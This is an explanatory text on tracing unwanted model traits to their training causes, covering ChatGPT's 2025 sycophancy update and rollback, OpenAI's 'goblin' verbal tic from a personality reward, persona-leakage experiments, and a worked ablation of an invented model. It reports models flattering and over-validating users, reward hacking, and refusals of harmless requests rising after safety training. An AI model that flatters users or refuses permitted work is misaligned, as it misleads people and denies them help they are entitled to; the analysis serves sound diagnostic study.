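Other evidence before the release was mixed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers created many versions of the update and gave a handful of them to some users in A/B tests, which compare how groups respond to different versions. Users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to validate the user.

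The two accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, people who read the answers noticed a problem that didn't show up in the metrics. The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward in particular, because they measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts those ratings.

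OpenAI released HH anyway, and then changed two things in quick succession:

| Dates in 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April to the evening of 27 April | HH | Original |
| Late on 27 April until the rollback began on 28 April | HH | Patched |
| About 24 hours from the start of the rollback | HH for some users, the previous version for others | Patched, at least for users still on HH |

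A user who saw less flattery early on Monday 28 April than on Saturday was seeing the effect of the new prompt, because the weights were the same. The remaining flattery would understate how much HH flattered users under its original prompt. By that night, the same user might have reached either set of weights, so any improvement since Saturday could have come from the prompt, the rollback or both. Screenshots from those days are useful only if they record the time and, ideally, the model version.

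The patch also made it easy to blame the wrong cause, a line in the old system prompt that told the model to match the user's "vibe". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an antidote. Willison (2025) published the old and new wording, and the new prompt told the model to avoid sycophantic flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old line had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been there for much longer. An instruction against flattery can reduce flattery whatever its cause.

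The rollback is better evidence, but only about the update as a whole, because it removed every change at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, GG, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The thumbs-up reward came only with the April update, so it cannot explain the flattery in GG.

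OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". This cautious wording fits the evidence. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams who examined what went into HH found it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. These accounts agree about user feedback, but they all rely on people at OpenAI, and none describes a version of HH retrained without the new reward.

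Other research makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on a selection of their own answers, chosen by a separate reward model. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, though only by 1.5 percentage points on average. A reward can therefore encourage sycophancy without anyone intending it. But as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out, it is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or the two together cause such a rise.

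### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger side effect, with better evidence about its source. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The model was using these creatures in metaphors, and GPT-5.4 did so even more.

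At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt that told the model to use playful language. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, these mentions were nearly 80 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it. If a general internet fashion for goblins had been the cause, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

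The prompt did not mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at the training. It took the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality and compared its scores for answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Answers with those words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. This is good evidence that training favoured such answers, but they may have scored higher because they were also more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again would test whether the word itself raised the score.

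OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The absolute rise without the prompt was presumably much smaller, because the starting rate was lower. Reused data may then have spread the habit further, since developers often train later models on earlier models' answers. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The same search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

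OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less. This could have happened without any change to the weights. If former Nerdy users had begun to see goblins as rarely as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. GPT-5.5 provided evidence about the weights that this drop could not, because it never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had after the retirement. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the habit was in its weights.

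For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that it appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction suppressed the model's habit of mentioning these creatures but didn't remove it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders could compare outputs with and without it to estimate how much the instruction reduced the mentions.

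OpenAI removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. A model trained with both changes would come close to the ablation this case needs, but it would not show how much the reward and the creature words had each contributed. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often such a model mentions creatures.

### Leakage, shared rewards and coupling

The goblins are clearer evidence of leakage between contexts than of a link between two traits. Training rewarded the habit under one prompt, and it also appeared under others. The Nerdy reward seems to have favoured both playfulness, arguably the targeted trait, and goblins, the untargeted one. A shared reward can make two traits increase together even if the model has no link between them.

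Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the leakage under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained copies of two small models to say "goblin", each copy under one of 15 system prompts, and tested each copy under the other prompts. The habit spread widely after training with "You are a helpful assistant" but stayed mostly confined to the training prompt with some others. They repeated the experiment with sycophancy, shorter reasoning and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test. Habits tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal activity further from its usual state, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

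Earlier training also mattered. When a first round of goblin training with no system prompt came before a second round under a specific prompt, the average gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. This is partly expected, because the first round had already taught the habit in the default context. But OpenAI's reuse of goblin-filled answers could have had a similar effect.

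If the company in the invented case used a scoring model to select its candid replies, that model may have scored cold ones higher. The company can test this by scoring pairs of replies that make the same criticisms, one in a warm tone and one in a cool tone. It should also keep B's answers out of the training data for the next snapshot until it has settled the question. Otherwise the next model could learn B's coldness even if the company has dropped the flattery fix.

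### The ablation of B

The company now retrains A with different parts of the update, replacing the parts it leaves out with neutral examples, and reruns the same 400 prompts. The row for neutral examples gives the average of the three earlier copies.

| Training added to A | Flattery | Warmth | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (snapshot A) | 30% | 70 | 4% |
| Neutral examples only | 29% | 68 | 7% |
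| Safety examples, without the flattery fix | 30% | 66 | 9% |
| Flattery fix, without the safety examples | 13% | 54 | 7% |
| Both (snapshot B) | 12% | 52 | 9% |

Without the flattery fix, the retrained model scores 66 for warmth instead of 52:

loss that depends on the fix = 66 − 52 = 14 points

95% interval = 14 ± 1.96 × 1.2 = 11.6 to 16.4 points

The fix accounts for 14 of the 18 points. Neutral training accounts for another 2 and the safety examples for the last 2, though an effect that small could be chance. Adding only the fix lowers warmth by the same 14 points, from 68 to 54, so there is no sign that the fix and the safety examples made each other's effects worse. The interval does not include variation between training runs, so the company should repeat the two most important runs, B and the version without the fix.

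The 14 points still include the scorer's reaction to missing praise, because the praise returns when the company removes the fix. Subtracting the earlier estimate of that reaction, 1.8 points, leaves a loss of about 12 points.

Refusals stay at 9% without the flattery fix, so the company has no evidence that the fix caused them. Without the safety examples, they fall to 7%, the average for neutral training. The safety examples are therefore more likely to have caused the last 2 points, but the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the interval runs from −1 to 5 and the company can't be sure. Users who blamed the flattery fix for both complaints were right about the coldness but probably wrong about the refusals.

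The ablation removes the candid replies as a whole, so the company still needs the version trained on those replies rewritten in a warm tone, with the rest of the update in place. It should compare that version's warmth with 66, the score without the fix, rather than with A's 70. Now that the company has accounted for drift and the safety examples, a score near 52 would make coupling the best explanation.
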